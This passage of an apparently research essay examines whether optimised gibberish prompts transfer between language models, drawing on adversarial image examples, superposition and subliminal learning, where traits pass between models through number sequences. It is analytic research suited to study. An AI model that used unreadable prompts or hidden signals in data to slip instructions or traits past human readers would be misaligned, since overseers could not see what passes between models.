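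The answer may depend on the prompt. A twin that includes "aerate soil" gives a model an obvious way to recover the request. RLPrompt's prompt for sorting news stories, "imentariesariesaryary", contains no instruction to recover, so the model seems more likely to process it through different steps from those it uses for a readable prompt. A single prompt could also work in both ways, with keyword tokens supplying the subject while the last token affects how the reply begins.

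### What happens inside a second model?

The three studies examine the internals of one model at a time, so they don't show whether a twin found on one model produces the same kind of internal state in another. Melamed and colleagues leave that question to future work. A twin could transfer even if the source model reconstructed its meaning and the target model responded to it in some other way.

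Two models' activations are hard to compare directly because the numbers in one model's vectors don't correspond to those in the other's. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested whether activations translated from one Pythia model would help another answer questions that require several steps. Adding them to the second model's own activations gave no reliable improvement, and replacing its activations with them made it fail almost every time. But the second model got only about 9% of the questions right without help, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a modest benefit.

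Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing models in *Signal in the Noise*. They collected pairs of features (components of a model's activations that respond to a recognisable subject) that seem unrelated in meaning but have similar directions in the activations of both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-small. They then asked two language models to look for a subtler connection within each pair, and at least one model found a plausible connection in only 28% of cases.

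They then put text snippets that strongly activate one feature of a pair in front of prompts to larger models, trying to bring tokens related to the other feature into the 30 most likely next tokens. For place names on Llama 3.1 70B, this worked 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random snippets. Across three subjects and three larger models, the advantage over random snippets ranged from almost nothing to 6 percentage points. For several other subjects, there was no clear effect.

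The abstract calls this transfer reliable, but the results with prompts are too weak to support that. Still, the small gains suggest that several models share some overlaps between apparently unrelated features. Gong and colleagues used snippets of existing text rather than optimised gibberish, and they didn't test whether twins rely on these overlaps.

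## Does transfer show that models share features with no human meaning?

Transfer shows that models have something in common, but it doesn't show that this is a feature with no human meaning. Many of the strings that transfer contain words related to the task, and a model can respond to those just by knowing English. The argument for non-semantic features goes like this:

1. Gibberish prompts have no meaning that people can recognise.
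2. They work on models that developers trained separately.
3. Separately trained models would respond alike to meaningless text only if they shared features that such text activates.
4. So language models share features that carry no human meaning.

Transfer shows that models share features with no human meaning only if "meaning" has the same sense throughout the argument, and it usually doesn't. The strings are meaningless in the sense that they aren't sentences, but the conclusion is surprising only if they have no relation to the natural prompt's topic.

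### Three senses of "non-semantic"

A prompt is non-semantic in a weak sense if its words relate to the request but don't form a grammatical sentence. The twin that contains "aerate soil" and the Hungarian word for "two" is an example. Every competent language model can connect those words with soil, so we should expect such a prompt to transfer at least somewhat.

In a middle sense, a token is non-semantic if it works through a statistical association that a reader wouldn't think of as its meaning. For example, the fragment "ipedia" makes an encyclopedic opening more likely, and a film director's name helps a model classify reviews. People can often explain these associations once they notice them, or find them by counting which words occur together in the training text. Models trained on similar text should learn similar associations.

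In the strong sense, "no human meaning" means that nobody can trace a token's effect to its meaning, its spelling or the words it usually appears with. RLPrompt's prompt for sorting news stories, "imentariesariesaryary", may be an example. It would be remarkable if separately trained models shared many such features.

A claim in the strong sense is always provisional, because someone may find the relation later. DALL-E 2's words for birds looked arbitrary until a philosopher noticed that they resembled Latin. Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models for an association.

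Also, text that people can't read can still have human meaning. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, models that translated sentences despite garbled instructions often also copied out the instruction, tried to correct it, or treated it as a cipher to decode. The instructions had an ordinary meaning, and the models were apparently better than people at recovering it.

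So nearly all gibberish prompts satisfy the first premise in the weak sense, but many published examples don't satisfy it in the strong sense, and nobody has checked most of the others.

### Some string was bound to work on one model

It isn't surprising that a search finds an unreadable string that works on one model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are around 10<sup>45</sup> ten-token strings. Even if only one in 10<sup>20</sup> had the intended effect, about 10<sup>25</sup> strings would work, nearly all of them unreadable.

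A second model is different, because the search didn't choose the string to suit it. If the two models had nothing in common, the string's chance of working on the second would be the same as any other string's, one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Transfer therefore means that

$$P(\text{works on B} \mid \text{works on A}) \gg P(\text{works on B})$$

where A is the source model and B is the target. When 62 of 100 twins get a top grade on GPT-4, coincidence is not a serious explanation. But the inequality doesn't reveal what the models have in common. A shared knowledge of the word "soil" would satisfy it as well as a shared feature that nobody understands.

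One in 10<sup>20</sup> is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on how strict the test is. A great many strings would probably work for a task such as sorting film reviews, so high accuracy on a second model is much weaker evidence there.

The same arithmetic applies to searches that use several models. Duan and colleagues chose strings that worked on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. With the figures above, about 10<sup>5</sup> strings would work on both by coincidence, since

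$$10^{45} \times 10^{-20} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{5}$$

So success on both source models wouldn't prove that they share anything. Success on GPT-4o can't be a coincidence of this kind, because the search didn't use that model. But the search favoured strings that suit both source models, so its results exaggerate how often typical gibberish prompts rely on something that models share.

### How separate are the models?

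Some of the models in these tests are closely related. The seven Pythia models that Melamed and colleagues compared were trained on the same text in the same order, so transfer between them is weak evidence about independently trained models. In the test on 14 chat models, at least three of the 13 targets belonged to the same Llama 2 family as the source, Vicuna-7B.

The relation between models can't explain most of that result, though. The three related models each gave 64 top-grade answers, while the other ten targets averaged 59, and one of those ten, Google's Gemini Pro, gave the most.

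The 2023 fact-retrieval study by Rakotonirina and colleagues lists each model's training text, so we can roughly check how shared training text affects transfer. BERT-base was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The next table compares each target model's accuracy using prompts found on BERT-base with its accuracy using prompts found on the target itself.

| Target model | Training text | Accuracy kept with BERT-base's prompts |
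|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | The same | 95% |
| DistilBERT | The same | 53% |
| RoBERTa-large | The same, plus news, web pages and stories | 86% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Web pages only | 77% |
| T5-large | Filtered web pages and Wikipedia | 77% |

DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, yet it kept the least. DistilRoBERTa kept far more, although it was trained on a different collection of text. Training on the same documents is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer, at least for these models from 2018 and 2019.

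But all five models had been trained on a great deal of English. Rakotonirina and colleagues expected transfer to come from this shared language, but their evidence was mixed, because their most general prompts overlapped less in meaning with handwritten ones.

### The precedent from image classifiers

The best evidence that separately trained networks can share features people don't recognise comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Other classifiers also mislabel many of these images.

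Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained this by distinguishing two kinds of useful feature. For them, a feature is any number that one can compute from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

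A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relation with a change δ too small for people to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

A faint texture that measures +0.2 in photographs of dogs and −0.2 in photographs of cats would predict the label perfectly. If an invisible change to the image could shift that measurement by 0.5, an attacker could turn a dog's +0.2 into −0.3, and a classifier that relies on the texture would label the dog a cat. Other classifiers that have learned to use the texture would mislabel the image too.

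To test whether such features really help with ordinary images, the researchers built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. They trained a normal classifier.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class and altered the image very slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
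4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on two collections, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and a restricted version of ImageNet (larger photographs).

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
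| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version in the last row, every dog might be relabeled "cat" and every cat "deer", so a classifier that learned what people see would label a normal dog "cat" and be wrong nearly every time. The new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary images.

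Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on altered images of the kind in the last row. Adversarial examples from the original classifier more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images, as one would expect if transfer depends on learning the same non-robust features.

### Adversarial images that don't transfer

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the alterations may also add faint traces of features that people can see. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes were random. This objection is weaker for the last row of the table, where relying on visible features would mostly lead to wrong answers.

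Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an image can fool one classifier without containing any useful feature. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers and searched for changes that fooled the original while the other ten still labeled the image correctly. These changes fooled the original 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

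Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. A classifier trained on the non-transferring images got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right and labelled 75.9% as the next class in the list, so it had learned from the visible content and had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

With ordinary adversarial examples, the results depended on how Nakkiran measured the size of a change. By one measure, the new classifier chose the correct class more often than the next class in the list (33.2% against 27.3%), which supports Ilyas and colleagues. By the other, it chose the next class more often (40.4% against 23.7%). Invisible features were useful in both cases, but not always more influential than visible ones.

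In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer or teach a new classifier anything useful, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

This exchange supports the idea that transfer needs a common cause, and shows that a search can find both inputs that have such a cause and inputs that lack one. Someone could apply Nakkiran's method to gibberish prompts by rewarding strings that work on one model and penalising those that work on others. If such strings were as easy to find as ordinary twins, a string's success on its source model would be almost no evidence about features that models share.

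The comparison with images is limited, however. A feature is "non-robust" if a tiny change can reverse it, but a twin may differ from its original in every token. A twin can also keep the original's most important words, such as "aerate soil", which probably help it work. The altered dog pictures worked despite what people could see in them.

### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment for language. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers for training a base model to act as an assistant. The instructions were too long for the search, so the researchers had GPT-4 shorten them and then found an unreadable version of each one. They left the answers in normal English.

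They trained three models from 2024 on the unreadable instructions and compared each with a copy trained on the readable, shortened ones. GPT-4o judged which copy gave better answers to ordinary requests. A win rate of 50% means that the two copies did equally well:

- Llama 3 8B: 49.8%
- Gemma 2 9B: 47.1%
- Llama 3 70B: 52.2%

The readable answers could teach a model a great deal without any instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the unreadable instructions contain what a model needs to learn. Duan and colleagues' own controls show this. In those controls, they trained models with random tokens in place of the instructions, and with no instructions at all. The next table gives overall scores on MixEval, which combines questions from many standard tests.

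| Training instructions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

On the two smaller models, empty instructions came within about four points of readable ones, so there was little left for the unreadable instructions to add. For Llama 3 8B, empty instructions even gave the best average on the multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 70B is the informative case, because there the unreadable instructions beat the empty ones by nearly 12 points. (It is also better to compare with empty instructions than with random tokens, which seem to do some harm, especially to Gemma.)

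So the largest model did learn something from the unreadable instructions, but it may have learned it from their keywords. The search starts from the words of the original instruction, and this experiment had no control with those words in random order. A model could learn to respond to a jumble of words about a topic with a good answer on that topic, which would also help it with readable requests.

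A follow-up experiment used school mathematics. Duan and colleagues made unreadable versions of 1,333 training problems and 654 test problems from GSM8K. They trained base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on several worked solutions to each problem, 14,886 examples in total. On the unreadable test problems, the four models averaged:

- 31.8% after training on unreadable problems
- 20.6% after training on readable problems
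- 14.5% after training with the problems left empty
- 11.9% after training with random tokens instead of the problems

Training on unreadable problems clearly helps models with new ones. The researchers conclude that the strings contain general "unnatural patterns" that a model can learn. They may be right, but the patterns could be quite ordinary. The same kind of search presumably leaves similar irrelevant tokens in every string, so a model could learn which tokens to ignore and how to reorder the rest. Training a model on shuffled problems and testing it on the optimised ones would show how much of the 11-point gain comes from learning to do this.

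Neither experiment reproduces the most important part of the image study, in which the visible content contradicted the label. In Duan and colleagues' training data, the recognisable words and the answer agree. Researchers could copy the image study more closely with film reviews. They could add a few optimised tokens to each positive review until a classifier classed it as negative, label it negative, and do the reverse for negative reviews. They would then train a new classifier on these reviews and test it on normal ones. Each review would need different tokens, or the new classifier could memorise a trigger. The researchers would also have to exclude words such as "awful" from the added tokens. If the new classifier did better than chance on normal reviews, the added tokens would contain useful information that people don't recognise.

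### Traits hidden in numbers

Research on subliminal learning offers a possible example of non-semantic features in the strong sense. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. The effect occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, so it would not explain transfer between unrelated models.

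In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found a weaker effect between different models. They varied what the teacher and student had in common, including their starting weights (the random numbers a network has before training) and the order of their training text. For each combination, they trained many students and counted those that preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did.

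| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
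| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts are well above chance. But the effect is far smaller when the models differ, so most of it seems to depend on the models being closely related.

It isn't clear that even this signal is non-semantic in the strong sense. Tang and colleagues measured how often the biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so in Pythia much of the signal was which numbers were common. If a preference changes how often a model writes certain numbers, the preference and the numbers are statistically associated, although nobody has explained why a particular animal should go with particular numbers.

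Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether keywords carry the effect. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the ten most likely next tokens, while the text contained no references to the animal. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, the effect fell sharply. Some of it survived when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So in this setting, the information that passed between different models was mostly about animal names. However, a little of the effect also passed between different models through the number sequences, which contain no animal names.

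*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and finds that the effect disappears when researchers train all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so it can't be purely an artefact of LoRA, but it is sensitive to the details of training.

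Subliminal learning suggests that different models share some faint associations that people wouldn't guess. It doesn't suggest that they are strong enough to make a gibberish prompt work, because a student model changes its weights over many examples, while a prompt has to work in a single reading.

### Overlapping features

Two models could also respond alike to an unrelated token because their ordinary, meaningful features overlap in similar ways. A model represents far more concepts than its vectors have numbers, so it can't give every concept a completely separate direction. Researchers call this superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the consequence with a formula:

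$$\text{reading of feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly feature *i* is active and **v**<sub>i</sub> is its direction. Suppose the directions for "stars" and "pottery" overlap by 0.1. A token that activates "pottery" with a strength of 10 adds 1 to the reading for "stars". Normal text rarely activates many such features together, but a search could combine several irrelevant tokens whose small effects add up.

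Such a string would transfer only if the second model's features overlapped in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and adversarial examples transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs shared a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and transfer rose to 98%. In image classifiers, the overlaps between classes were also similar across training runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

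*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, based on toy models and an image classifier. Neither study tested language models. Gong and colleagues experimented with text snippets and found only small effects of this kind.

If overlap explained transfer, the argument's conclusion would be partly right, because an irrelevant token would move several models in the same direction and no reader would see why. But the models would not have to contain features with no human meaning, since all the features involved could be ordinary concepts.

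There is good evidence that separately trained models share ordinary concepts. *SharedSAE* (2026) looked for features common to four language models and labelled 90 of them. For 88 of these, the same concept fitted the feature in all four models. Because the researchers selected these features from a larger set of candidates, the result doesn't show how many shared features have no obvious label.

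### What does each explanation predict?

The rival explanations make different predictions, though several could be true at once.

| Explanation of transfer | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving keywords | The keywords alone should do almost as well as the whole string, and strings without them should fail | Shuffled words do much of the work, but optimised strings do better |
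| Common training text, tokeniser or ancestry | Transfer should weaken as models become less alike | A small effect for twins, a large one for traits hidden in numbers |
| Searching on several models | Strings found on one model should rarely transfer | Twins found on Vicuna alone often got good answers elsewhere |
| Lenient grading | Transfer should shrink under stricter measures | No one has measured KL distances on most of the targets |
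| Overlapping features | Irrelevant tokens should transfer best between models with similar training text | Tests on toy networks and image classifiers only |
| Shared non-semantic features | Strings with no related tokens should transfer, even between unrelated models | No direct test |

Keywords are the best-supported explanation for transfer. They are visible in many of the strings, they explain transfer between very different models, and Duan and colleagues' strings did much worse when the search couldn't use the original words. The optimised strings did beat shuffled keywords, but this may be because the search added related words and restored some of the word order, which wouldn't require any non-semantic features.

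Lenient grading probably explains some of the success on the company questions. Answers only had to contain the right keywords, so a model might pass by copying the garbled passage, as models sometimes did in the translation study. Copying can't explain the gain on the mathematics problems, where a model has to calculate a number that usually isn't in the passage.

Searching on several models can't be the main explanation for transfer, because Melamed and colleagues searched on only one. Shared ancestry can't be either, because the twins found on Vicuna worked well on Gemini Pro. Both may still increase transfer.

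Models may still share non-semantic features, but the evidence can be explained without them. The third premise is therefore too strong, because models trained on the same language can respond alike to the same gibberish even if every feature they share is meaningful to people.

### What do the researchers themselves conclude?

The three groups that have written most directly about this disagree less than their titles suggest.

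Deng and colleagues, who developed RLPrompt, come closest to making the full argument. They write that prompting "may not follow human language patterns" and that models of different types largely share the structures that prompts activate. Their best evidence is the transfer between RoBERTa and GPT-2. But they admit that they hadn't looked closely at the patterns in the prompts, which they call a possible "secret language". Many of their sentiment prompts also contained ordinary English words such as "absolutely".

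Duan and colleagues write that unreadable strings contain "latent features" that many models can use, and that this is an inherent property of language models rather than a fault in particular ones. Their paper's title echoes Ilyas and colleagues' title. But they also say that models use the strings by picking out the keywords and inferring how they fit together. If so, the features are latent only in that people have trouble reading them, and the strings are non-semantic in the weak sense. Their results fit that modest claim well.

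Rakotonirina and colleagues argue in *Evil twins are not that evil* that gibberish prompts are a by-product of the way models process all language. Their main evidence is that deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens has similar effects on normal text and gibberish prompts. They suggest that models use a simplified form of language in which not every word has a definite grammatical role. They compare this to the way image classifiers rely on superficial correlations, citing Ilyas and colleagues. Their view doesn't quite imply that models read as people do, and it allows for non-semantic features in the middle sense.

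Their account is the most plausible of the three, but they didn't test transfer. They analysed prompts on six Pythia and OLMo models, using a separate set of strings for each model. A feature can be a normal part of how one model processes text and still be absent from another.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A good experiment would independently vary whether a string contains recognisable keywords and how closely the source and target models are related. The explanations would then predict different patterns of transfer.

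| Explanation | Keywords kept, related models | Keywords kept, unrelated models | Keywords removed, related models | Keywords removed, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving keywords | High | High | Low | Low |
| Common training text or ancestry | High | Low | High | Low |
| Shared non-semantic features | High | High | High | High |

Overlapping features would probably make prompts transfer well between related models, even without keywords, and less well between unrelated ones. A mixture of causes would give intermediate results, so the sizes of the differences would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

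The search should use one source model and a cold start. To remove keywords, researchers could ban tokens from the search in two stages. They would first ban the original words, their synonyms and translations, and any recognisable pieces of these. A string that still worked would be non-semantic in at least the middle sense. They would then also ban tokens that occur unusually often near the topic's words in the training text. One measure of this is

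$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often tokens *a* and *b* occur close together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each occurs at all. The result is zero if the tokens are unrelated and positive if they attract each other. Strings that survived this stage would be candidates for the strong sense. It requires models with public training text, such as Pythia and OLMo.

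Related models could be training runs that differ only in their starting weights or data order, as in the study by Tang and colleagues. Researchers would need to check that the models differ as described. Tang and colleagues found that published Pythia variants had the same starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones, and had to train new models. Unrelated models should have different developers, training text and tokenisers.

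The measure should be the KL distance on fresh replies, compared with two other strings on the same target model:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{transferred}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{own}}}$$

Here *D*<sub>own</sub> is the distance for a twin made on the target itself under the same ban, and *D*<sub>random</sub> is the distance for a string of random tokens. If *D*<sub>own</sub> is 10, *D*<sub>random</sub> is 40 and the transferred twin's distance is 25, transfer is 0.5, halfway between a random string and the target's own twin. The random string should end with the same token as the transferred twin. Otherwise, the last token's ordinary effect on how a reply begins could be mistaken for a shared hidden feature.

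The main difficulty is that banning keywords will probably make the twins worse on their source model, and a string that barely works there can't be expected to work on other models. The comparison should therefore include only strings that fit the source model equally well, which may mean running many searches and discarding most of the results. If the search rarely found a good match without related tokens, that would suggest gibberish prompts usually depend on them. Good matches without those tokens could still exist, since any search explores only a tiny part of the possibilities.
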